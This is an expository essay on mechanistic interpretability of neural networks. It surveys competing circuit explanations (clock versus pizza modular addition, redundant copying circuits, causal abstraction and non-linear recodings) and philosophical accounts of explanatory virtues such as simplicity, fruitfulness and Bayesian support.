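pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. In a clock network, the score of the right answer shouldn't depend on the distance between the inputs.

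Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions on two transformers that add modulo 59 with perfect accuracy, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in the right answer's score remains among pairs of inputs that are equally far apart. The result was 0.85 for the network with ordinary attention, which fits the clock, and 0.17 for the network with constant attention, which fits the pizza.

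The second network used several circles, so they also reduced its inputs to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained more than 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75 percent. Without the pizza hypothesis, a researcher might have taken 75 percent as evidence that the clock account was nearly right. Using several circles partly makes up for the pizza method's weakness, because pairs that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on another. The network's accuracy was 33 percent with one circle and 91 percent with three.

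The method a network learned depended on its design. When Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention from constant to normal, networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. They suggest that attention makes it easier to multiply the inputs, which the clock requires, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values. Some networks may use both methods at once. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clear circles, so neither account explains every network that solves the task.

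### A proposed unification

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and other proposed solutions are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the two cosets share only one member.

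A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate ones. The weights of a typical neuron rise and fall like a wave as the input number increases. Rearranging the numbers around a circle so that the wave completes one cycle puts the numbers that activate the neuron next to each other. These numbers form an approximate coset. Combining the approximate cosets of several neurons with different waves can identify the right answer.

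The researchers trained fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, simple waves matched nearly all the neurons well. Accuracy often stayed at 100 percent when the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves, including more complicated ones in the later layers of transformers. After the rearrangement, neurons from clock and pizza networks look alike. The number of different waves grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts for networks that reliably separate right from wrong answers. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to learn waves that give exact cosets, which is evidence that cosets matter when available.

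The finding of approximate cosets does little to decide between the two explanations. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as an arc of a circle on which a wave that completes one cycle is positive. Every such wave has one of these arcs, so any neuron with wave-like input weights meets the definition. These waves also come directly from the irreducible representations of modular addition, so the same evidence fits Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's representation account. McCracken and colleagues nevertheless side with Stander and colleagues and consider the representation account refuted as a universal explanation. They don't cite Wu and colleagues, who had derived both observations from one set of formulas the year before.

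The unification describes what all these networks have in common, but it doesn't settle whether a particular network is a clock or a pizza. McCracken and colleagues deliberately leave out how the weights combine the two inputs, and compare the two circuits to programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. The circuits are still competing explanations of how the inputs are combined, and Zhong and colleagues' measurements still distinguish them.

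Wu and colleagues unified their two accounts by adding detail instead. Their formulas imply both earlier observations and also describe how neurons fit together, but that description was false for 45 of the 100 networks. All 100 networks satisfied both observations, so a researcher who checked only those would have had no sign that the networks differed.

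## When several explanations score equally well

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions fit only one set of parameter values. Méloux and colleagues extend the term to explanations of a network's behaviour, which are identifiable under a given standard if exactly one explanation meets it. In the earlier network where heads a and b can each supply the answer, the circuits {a}, {b} and {a, b} all have a faithfulness of 1, so requiring that score doesn't identify a single circuit. Researchers can easily miss such ties because a circuit search usually returns one result, which they then call "the" circuit for the task.

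### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to check every candidate. One is the earlier network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible one without the rest of the network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then interpreted each of these circuits neuron by neuron, looking for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activations given the gates already assigned to earlier neurons. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete sets of gate labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

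They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from the algorithm. Using AND, OR and negation, they could write XOR as 56 formulas short enough for the network's depth. They took two of these formulas and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they moved activations between runs and checked whether the network and the formula still agreed. Both formulas matched perfectly, in 159 places in total.

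Larger networks had many more explanations. The table shows medians for networks trained on a single logic gate, leaving out networks for which the search found nothing.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Explanations, circuit first | Explanations, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2 percent did in the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first counts are lower limits, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70 percent of the network. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, and any valid circuit in the earlier layers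 could continue into each of these.

These counts treat any difference in components or gate labels as a different explanation, apart from swapping the labels 0 and 1, so some of the differences are trivial. For example, adding a connection with no effect to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. The same neuron can also fit more than one gate label. A neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Both labels can be consistent if other neurons supply the rest of the information that later neurons need. Describing the neuron as a count would make both labels unnecessary, but the search allowed only two values per step. The tests are also easy to pass because XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise.

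The 45,702 explanations of the XOR network therefore amount to fewer than 45,702 different theories of how it works, but removing the trivial differences may still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues say that most of their explanations are incompatible by their definition, and that preferring the smallest circuits didn't narrow them to one.

### Different circuits for copying text

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run the same search several times and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D and, later, A B C, the model should predict D. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition that matched the tokens' natural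 frequencies. They ran the ACDC search three times per condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved copying in the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were also interchangeable between prompts from different bands. From the structural differences alone, a researcher might have concluded that the models copy rare tokens by a separate mechanism. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results for circuit structure, transfer and the shared core.

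Repeated searches within one band also returned different circuits. The paper's explanation is that the models have redundant routes. The search has to leave one of these routes in place, and small differences in the data can determine which.

To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two tasks, and the same tests then detected the difference. The result for copying is still limited because the tests could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The tests also didn't cover token positions or features within components.

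The choice of scoring method can hide how much these circuits differ. Testing a circuit by whole components, as in the original study of the indirect-object task, leaves connections active that aren't part of the circuit. In the Pythia models, this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Two circuits that run the same algorithm in different places are incompatible explanations by Méloux and colleagues' definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts them as one mechanism if they work equally well on each other's inputs. Its evidence supports the claim that no band has its own mechanism. Transfer between bands doesn't show that all the circuits run the same algorithm, since two different copying algorithms could both work on every band. The shared core and the interchangeable activations are better evidence of a single algorithm.

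### Alternative groups of neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) starts from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* that it could solve by first identifying the main character, Simba. Removing 18 neurons made it answer "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. The demonstration didn't show whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether removing a different set would have had the same effect.

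Yavuz tested similar riddles on three smaller models. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tried all 4,096 subsets of them, overwriting the activations in each subset with those from the first-step question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as changed if the model ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one.

| Model | Riddles changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest sufficient subset | Changed riddles with two non-overlapping subsets |
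|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 never changed an answer. The full selected group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 riddles whose answers changed, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These subsets needn't be rival mechanisms, because the neurons' effects are nearly additive. The sum of the separate effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84 to 90 percent of the variation between subsets. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2.4, any five neurons can reverse it, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If it starts at 3.9, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap.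 Consistent with this, Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets for 13 of the 15 riddles with a starting preference below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher one. This finding is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the threshold after looking at the data for one model.

A separate experiment shows how a group of neurons can score well under a false explanation. In Qwen3-0.6B, zero-ablating 12 selected neurons lowered the preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 percent. Ablating random neurons had almost no effect, and the selected group's effect held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Like the earlier neuron whose activation stays close to 8, they supply a roughly constant signal that the model depends on. There is no evidence that they identify the city, although the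 ablation results alone could suggest that they hold information about the capitals.

### Causal abstraction

The algorithm-first search tests a claim about causal abstraction, a relation between an algorithm and a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this relation with an algorithm for four binary inputs. Its first step checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match and, separately, whether inputs 3 and 4 match. Its second step answers yes if the two checks have the same result.

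The hand-built network uses two neurons for the first check. One outputs how much input 1 exceeds input 2, and the other outputs how much input 2 exceeds input 1. Each outputs 0 if there is no excess. Under the mapping, the two neurons represent "match" when their activations are equal.

The test uses interchange interventions, the same kind of swap used to train the InterpBench networks. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and copies the two neurons' activations into a run on another input, the base. The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the algorithm and checks whether its answer matches the network's. Roughly speaking, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the answers match after every such intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which they match.

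Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. The table compares the two-step algorithm with a rival hypothesis that the two neurons store only the value of input 1.

| Source input | Two-step algorithm predicts | Rival predicts | Network answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | no | yes | no |

The first source input doesn't distinguish the hypotheses, but the second refutes the rival. Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, while interchange interventions also test swaps that should change it in a particular way.

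Trained networks often spread a value across many neurons. For example, two neurons might hold p + q and p − q. Neither holds p alone, but half of their sum is p. A researcher can recode the activations in this way, replace p with its value from another run, and convert the result back into activations, so the recoding must be reversible. A method called distributed alignment search adjusts the recoding until the interventions produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. In earlier work on a network trained on a version of the equality task, Geiger and others found no match between the algorithm's steps and separate groups of neurons. They found one after rotating a layer's activations, a linear recoding in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones.

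### What an unrestricted mapping can match

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the recoding can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one after another, as with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
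- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give every step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The proof constructs a recoding that in effect contains a table of the answers the algorithm predicts for every swap of numbers between runs. It gives each pattern of activations that occurs in a layer a new code, in which any one number identifies the pattern. Each number therefore also determines the value of every step in the algorithm. Swapping a number between runs usually creates a code that no ordinary run produces. The recoding can convert such a code into any unused pattern of activations, so it is built to produce one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. There are always enough unused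 patterns because the inputs are countable and the possible real-valued activations are not.

A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how a recoding can find a step that the circuit doesn't use. The circuit computes the answer to the equality task directly from all four inputs. A separate part records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else uses that record. A researcher can still work out whether the second pair matches by comparing the record with the answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too.

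On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the record is "match" and the answer is no. Suppose the researcher changes the first check to "no match" and keeps the recovered second check at "no match". Converting back then changes the stored answer to yes, as the two-step algorithm predicts. The circuit never combines two checks, but every other swap also works because the recoding overwrites the answer.

Some explanations can still be refuted despite the theorem. In the hand-built network with two neurons for the first check, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both leave these neurons at 0, so the layer loses information and the second assumption fails. The rival hypothesis predicts different answers when these two inputs serve as sources, so it needs the layer to distinguish them. No recoding of the layer can recover the difference, so the rival remains false there.

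### Alignment with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested how easy such recodings are to find in practice. They trained reversible neural networks as recodings and applied them to networks that compare two pairs of number lists. With linear recodings, the two-step algorithm matched a trained network's early layers much better than its third layer, but with nonlinear recodings it matched every layer almost perfectly. Even in a network with random weights, the best alignment was more than 80 percent accurate on this yes-or-no task.

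They then tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm records the order of the names in one intermediate step, then chooses the name that should come next. With nonlinear recodings, it aligned with models of every size, including two that never learned the task. It aligned perfectly with models that had random weights.

The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network performs the task. The recoding was trained on the algorithm's answers, so it must have supplied an ability that the network lacked. A researcher who looked only at intervention accuracy would have concluded that an untrained model runs the algorithm.

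Some alignments failed, however. Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that stores the first list of numbers and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy on new inputs stayed at about 50 percent under every kind of recoding. A recoding trained on only 1,000 examples exceeded 99 percent on those examples, which suggests it had memorised them. In another experiment, an alignment trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. So even when a perfect mapping exists, researchers may not be able to learn one that works beyond the training examples.

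### Allowing only linear mappings

One response is to permit only linear recodings, as most studies already do. The theorem's construction then no longer works, and whether a linear alignment exists depends on the network itself. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear alignments improved roughly as the model's performance did, and were nearly perfect only at the end of training.

The restriction also has some basis in how networks work, because later components take weighted sums of earlier activations and so can easily use information that is stored linearly. But the assumption that a network stores information linearly can be wrong. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store each symbol's position in the size of a vector. No linear recoding can separate out that information. Geiger and colleagues know of no such example in a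 pretrained language model.

Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more plausible but admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear recodings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may perform some computation that the network doesn't.

Even a strict limit on mappings doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues matched each step to a group of whole neurons, without any rotation, and still found 159 perfect matches.

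### Weighing accuracy against complexity

Researchers could penalise complex nonlinear recodings instead of banning all nonlinear ones. They faced the same choice with probes, classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself instead of detecting it. Researchers tried controlling for what a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring its description length. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never settled the debate over probe complexity.

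Plotting the trade-off does reveal something about a network. In the 410-million-parameter model, a recoding with eight layers aligned almost perfectly throughout training, and even before training began. Recodings with one or two layers aligned that well only later in training. Training therefore made the algorithm's step easier to extract, which the eight-layer results alone would not have shown.

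Choosing a point on the plot means deciding how much extra accuracy justifies an additional layer. Suppose one algorithm reaches 95 percent accuracy with a one-layer recoding, and its rival reaches 99 percent with four layers. Nothing in the network determines whether the gain of four percentage points justifies three more layers. As with description length, the ranking can also change with how researchers measure complexity.

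### Testing explanations on new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping, however complex, that passes every intervention. A researcher can still use such a mapping to control the network's answers. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

They argue that people rarely want to explain a fixed list of inputs. People see only a sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after more training. Most tasks are also open-ended. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child does this by running the two-step algorithm, they should also succeed with arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. A table of answers for shapes and faces gives no prediction about arrows.

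Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others that used linear mappings to locate an algorithm's variables in language models. The results helped predict whether the models would succeed on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

The failed alignment on new names shows what this standard can detect. The network and the algorithm were the same for both sets of names, so the drop in accuracy shows that the learned mapping depended on the names in its training data. A test on familiar names could not have revealed this. Researchers also need to check that the network succeeds on the new inputs, because if it doesn't, even a correct account of its old behaviour could fail the test.

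Generalisation also depends on the researcher's aims, because someone has to decide which new inputs belong to the task. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this and say that good explanations suit their users' goals. But if researchers fix the new inputs before they compare explanations, the result depends on the network and the mapping, not on which explanation they prefer. Two explanations can still generalise equally well, either because they describe redundant parts of the network or because they are the same explanation in different words.

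### Equivalent explanations and real conflicts

Sun and Toneva (2026) give a test for the second possibility in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For example, an algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results is equivalent to one that checks for mismatches instead, because only the labels are reversed. The earlier programs, one that checks two numbers separately and one that finds the larger, aren't equivalent, because a layer that keeps only the larger number can implement the second but not the first.

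This definition also depends on which mappings researchers allow. If the mappings can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so the definition would treat all of those algorithms as equivalent for those networks.

Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence without knowing the algorithms. They make variants of two networks by changing components outside their circuits, then test whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is near 1 if similarity doesn't distinguish the networks and near 0 if it always does.

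One test used six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each. Four sort the numbers first, and the other two count to find duplicates. Networks that shared an algorithm scored high with each other. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between the two groups. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method relies on a linear measure of similarity and on researchers correctly identifying the components outside the circuit.

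Explanations that aren't equivalent can both be true, as with the circuits {a} and {b}. Researchers can likewise combine the alternative copying circuits in Pythia, or the non-overlapping neuron groups in the riddles, into a fuller account. Explanations conflict if they give the same component different roles and so predict different answers after some intervention. Researchers can then look for that intervention, such as the second source input in the equality example.

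Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. That depends on the kind of control. A researcher can change the answer to a riddle using only one of several sufficient groups of neurons, but disabling a behaviour requires finding every route that can produce it.

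## Inference to the best explanation and the link from virtue to truth

When two explanations pass the same tests, a researcher can still prefer the simpler one, or the one that covers more behaviours. Philosophers disagree about whether these virtues are reasons to believe an explanation or only to work with it. Their arguments also bear on the numerical measures, because each measure roughly corresponds to a virtue.

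| Measure | Closest virtue | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Accuracy | Tests one prediction, about ablating everything outside the circuit |
| Loss recovered | Accuracy | Tests one prediction, about the average loss after the permitted swaps |
| Completeness | Accuracy over more experiments | Depends on how many knockouts researchers try |
| Minimality | Parsimony (few entities) | Can keep interchangeable parts |
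| Length of the hypothesis in bits | Conciseness | Depends on the language |
| Length including corrections | Accuracy and conciseness together | Trades one bit of fit for one bit of brevity |

Completeness is the hardest virtue to classify, but it is better seen as a stricter kind of accuracy than as a kind of simplicity. It requires the circuit to match the network even when the same parts are removed from both, and faithfulness is the same test with nothing removed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi group completeness with simplicity, although a complete circuit often needs more parts, such as both of two interchangeable heads. Their grouping makes some sense if simplicity means ease of use, because a researcher with a complete circuit can ignore the rest of the network whichever part of the circuit they remove.

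The table has no measure of scope, the virtue of explaining many things. A circuit that explains one behaviour gets the same scores whether or not its parts also explain others.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "explanatory virtue" for properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They call the properties that researchers look for "explanatory values", and want the field's values to match the virtues. Their list of virtues draws on probability theory, Kuhn's criteria, the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary, and the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that explanations appeal to general laws.

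The probabilistic definitions are the most exact. Let E be an explanation and x₁, x₂ and so on the results of experiments, and write P(x | E) for the probability of x if E is true. Accuracy is the probability that E gives to all the results together. Its logarithm has two parts:

log accuracy = descriptiveness + co-explanation

descriptiveness = log P(x₁ | E) + log P(x₂ | E) + …

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

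Descriptiveness measures how well E predicts each result separately. Co-explanation measures how much better E predicts the results together than it would if they were unrelated.

Precision is the expected log accuracy if the explanation is true. An explanation that leaves eight names equally likely has a precision of −3 bits, and one that leaves two has −1 bit. Precision also has two parts, power and unification, which are the expected versions of descriptiveness and co-explanation. Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data that nobody had when it was devised.

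Suppose a network can copy repeated phrases and names, and either of two heads, g or h, might be responsible for each task. Researchers ablate g and find that the network can no longer do either task. The table compares three accounts they might have held before the experiment.

| Account | Probability of each result | Probability of both | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | Log accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
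| One head does both tasks, equally likely g or h | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 bits | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Each task independently uses g or h, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 bits | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| Each task independently uses g with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.3 bits | 0 bits | −0.3 bits |

The account with one shared head gains 1 bit of co-explanation, because the joint probability, 0.5, is twice the product of the separate probabilities, 0.25. It is also easier to refute, because it would have been false if ablating g had stopped only one of the tasks.

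The last account fits best, although it leaves out co-explanation. Co-explanation is already part of accuracy, so a researcher who rewarded both would count the same evidence twice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their virtues overlap. They don't say how to combine them into one score, but they single out simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework grades methods by the virtues they reward. They find that current methods reward accuracy and testability much more than unification, co-explanation or general laws. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and give it no credit for sharing parts with the circuit for a related task, even though induction heads seem to be used in many tasks. Sparse autoencoders do slightly better because one dictionary has to describe every activation in a layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think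 compact proofs are promising because they reward accuracy and simplicity directly, but nobody knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models.

They compare researchers who only catalogue a model's features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved. The theorem by He and colleagues about networks that multiply group elements is the kind of general law they want. It predicts what training will produce in a class of networks, under simplified conditions. Such a law can also be evidence about a particular network, because it makes some explanations more probable before anyone examines its internals.

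### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch contrasts two explanations of the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits the underworld. The myth implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is testable and false. A storyteller could also replace the characters without changing this prediction. The modern explanation, that the earth's axis is tilted, has no details that we could change so freely, and it correctly implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons.

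Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this idea as a score:

hard-to-vary score = log accuracy − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if its score is a local maximum, meaning that no small edit would raise it. The score has the form of a penalised fit. If complexity is the length of the hypothesis in bits, the score is the negative of the two-part description length, so it also depends on the choice of language. The earlier hypotheses A and B, with total lengths of 1,100 and 1,050 bits, would score −1,100 and −1,050.

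Explanation A can be hard to vary even if its rival B scores better, because getting from A to B might take many edits, all but the last of which make the explanation worse. If both are hard to vary, we can't use that criterion to choose between them.

The maximum must also be strict to capture Deutsch's point, because replacing one goddess with another whose description is equally long leaves the score unchanged. Under the strict version, an account that names only one of two interchangeable heads is easy to vary, since an account naming the other would be equally faithful.

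### Virtues as signs of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define virtues as signs of truth, so the properties on their list are virtues only if they indicate truth. For arguments that they do, the two refer to the philosopher Samuel Schindler's 2018 book, and they cite Richard Swinburne's view that simplicity is evidence of truth.

Of the explanatory virtues, fruitfulness has the best claim to be linked to truth. General relativity predicted that starlight would bend near the sun by a definite amount, and astronomers measured that amount during an eclipse in 1919. People can adjust a false theory to fit facts they already know, but nobody could have adjusted general relativity to fit a measurement that hadn't been made. The equivalent for a network is to settle on an explanation before testing it on new inputs or interventions. The OpenAI team's explanation of the bracket-counting circuit passed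 a test of this kind. It implied that the full model should fail on long lists, and the model did.

Schindler also has a test for ad hoc additions, which people make to protect a theory from data that don't fit it. An addition is ad hoc if it explains the data but neither the original theory nor background knowledge supports it. Redwood Research's team had separate evidence that their parenthesis checker detects when a string starts with a closing parenthesis, so adding this check to their hypothesis wasn't ad hoc. If they had invented the check only to reduce the remaining loss, they would have recovered the same share of the loss, but with less reason to trust the result.

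The case for simplicity is less general. In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, Woodward (2025) notes that statisticians prove links between simplicity and successful prediction, but only for exact definitions of simplicity, such as the number of free parameters, and under specific assumptions about the data. In a longer draft of the same work, Woodward (2024) endorses the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that simplicity is evidence only when facts about the particular subject make it so.

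Researchers know some of these facts about a network because they chose how to train it. The OpenAI team forced most of their model's weights to be 0, which is a good reason to expect few connections in the true account of any of its behaviours. But GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspect encouraged backup heads, so a preference for the smallest circuit is much harder to justify for that model.

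### Virtues as priors and likelihoods

A Bayesian measures belief with probabilities and updates them on new evidence with Bayes' theorem. For two rival explanations, the theorem says:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one ÷ probability of the evidence under the other)

The old odds come from the explanations' prior probabilities, and the probabilities in brackets are called likelihoods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on work by Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, in which a virtue counts only because it raises an explanation's probability through its prior or its likelihood. Accuracy raises the likelihood, and simplicity can raise the prior.

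This view explains why an explanation can be very strong on some virtues and still be a poor one. Wojtowicz and DeDeo observe that conspiracy theories are unusually good at connecting separate facts and at explaining details that the official account leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that these theories usually fail on simplicity, because they need many extra assumptions to explain away contrary evidence. In Bayesian terms, their likelihood is high but their prior is very low.

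How strongly a high faithfulness score supports a circuit depends on how often incorrect circuits score as high. Suppose a researcher gives a circuit a 20 percent chance of being correct, and it then scores above 0.9. If 95 percent of correct circuits and 60 percent of incorrect ones score this high, the odds that the circuit is correct rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × (0.95 ÷ 0.60), or about 0.40, which is a probability of only 28 percent. If just 5 percent of incorrect circuits scored above 0.9, the probability would rise to 83 percent. Researchers can estimate the rate for incorrect circuits using networks with planted mechanisms, although the rate may differ in natural networks.

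Most mechanistic hypotheses don't come with likelihoods. If a circuit produces a logit difference of 3.2 and the intact network produces 4.0, the hypothesis that the circuit is the whole mechanism is strictly false. To assign it a likelihood, a researcher has to decide how large an error to expect from a good but approximate explanation, and that decision can determine which of the competing explanations they choose.

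Philosophers disagree about what explanation adds if Bayes' theorem already does this. Yunus Prasetya's *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* distinguishes several answers. One is that judging explanations is a shortcut for people who can't calculate the probabilities. Another is that we can use explanatory quality to judge which priors and likelihoods are reasonable.

On a third view, after calculating how much the evidence supports a hypothesis, we should add extra confidence if the hypothesis explains the evidence well. Suppose the evidence should raise someone's confidence in a hypothesis from 50 to 67 percent, but they raise it to 80 percent because the hypothesis explains the evidence so well. Before seeing the evidence, this person accepts that it would justify only 67 percent, yet plans to raise their confidence to 80. Many philosophers reject the view because of this inconsistency.

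William Roche and Sober argue that explanatory quality adds nothing to the evidence. Suppose 60 percent of the heavy smokers in a dataset have lung cancer. The best estimate of the chance that Smith, another heavy smoker, has it is 60 percent, and learning that smoking causes cancer doesn't change that estimate. Similarly, if ablating a head changed the answer on 60 percent of test sentences, then 60 percent is a good estimate of the chance that it will change the answer on the next one, whether or not the head copies names. But a mechanistic hypothesis usually implies more than an overall frequency. If the head copies names, ablating it should change the answer on particular sentences and not on others, and testing those predictions can raise or lower the hypothesis's probability as any other evidence would.

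### Lovely explanations and likely ones

Some virtues make an explanation less probable. The claim that a pole is between 5 and 6 metres tall is more informative than the claim that it is between 4 and 6 metres tall, but it can't be more probable, because the second claim is true whenever the first is. The same goes for mechanisms. Woodward compares the hypothesis that aspirin relieves headaches with the hypothesis that it does so through a particular mechanism. The second would explain more if it were true, but data showing only that headaches improve after aspirin don't support that mechanism over any other.

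Lipton distinguishes the loveliest explanation, which would provide the most understanding if true, from the likeliest one. The two can conflict in mechanistic explanations of neural networks. The claim that something in GPT-2's late layers determines which name the model outputs is very likely to be true but explains almost nothing, while a full account of how 26 heads interact is much lovelier but far more likely to contain a mistake. Similarly, the most specific version of Redwood Research's hypothesis about the parenthesis checker recovered less of the loss than the less specific versions.

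This point doesn't refute Lipton's view, because a vague account and a detailed version of it can both be true. Lipton claims that scientists use loveliness to choose between accounts that can't both be true, such as two different mechanisms for aspirin. This requires some reason to think that the lovelier mechanism is also likelier, which the arguments for particular virtues have to supply.

### Worthier of belief without being more probable

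Prasetya proposes that some virtues justify belief without changing any probabilities. The proposal depends on rejecting the idea that we may believe whatever is probable enough. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but if we believe that each one will lose, our beliefs contradict the fact that one will win.

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Lara Buchak, concerns a stolen phone. The only suspects are Jake and Barbara, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is 10 ÷ 11, or 91 percent, but many people think this doesn't justify believing that he did. Now suppose men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but the phone's owner has received photographs that incriminate Jake, which raise the probability to 91 percent. It now seems reasonable to believe that Jake took it. According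 to Prasetya, the difference is that the hypothesis now explains why he took it.

Similarly, suppose 10 out of 11 networks with a certain design add numbers by the clock method. A researcher who hasn't looked inside a new network of this design could be 91 percent confident that it uses the same method, but it would be odd to publish this as a finding about that network. A measurement from inside the network would be a better basis for belief, even if it supported the same 91 percent confidence.

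But the examples don't show that explanatory virtue makes the difference. In another of Buchak's cases, a witness who is right 90 percent of the time reports seeing Jake take the phone. It again seems reasonable to believe that he took it, although we learn nothing about his motive. The witness's report and the photographs both concern Jake in particular, just as the measurement concerns the particular network.

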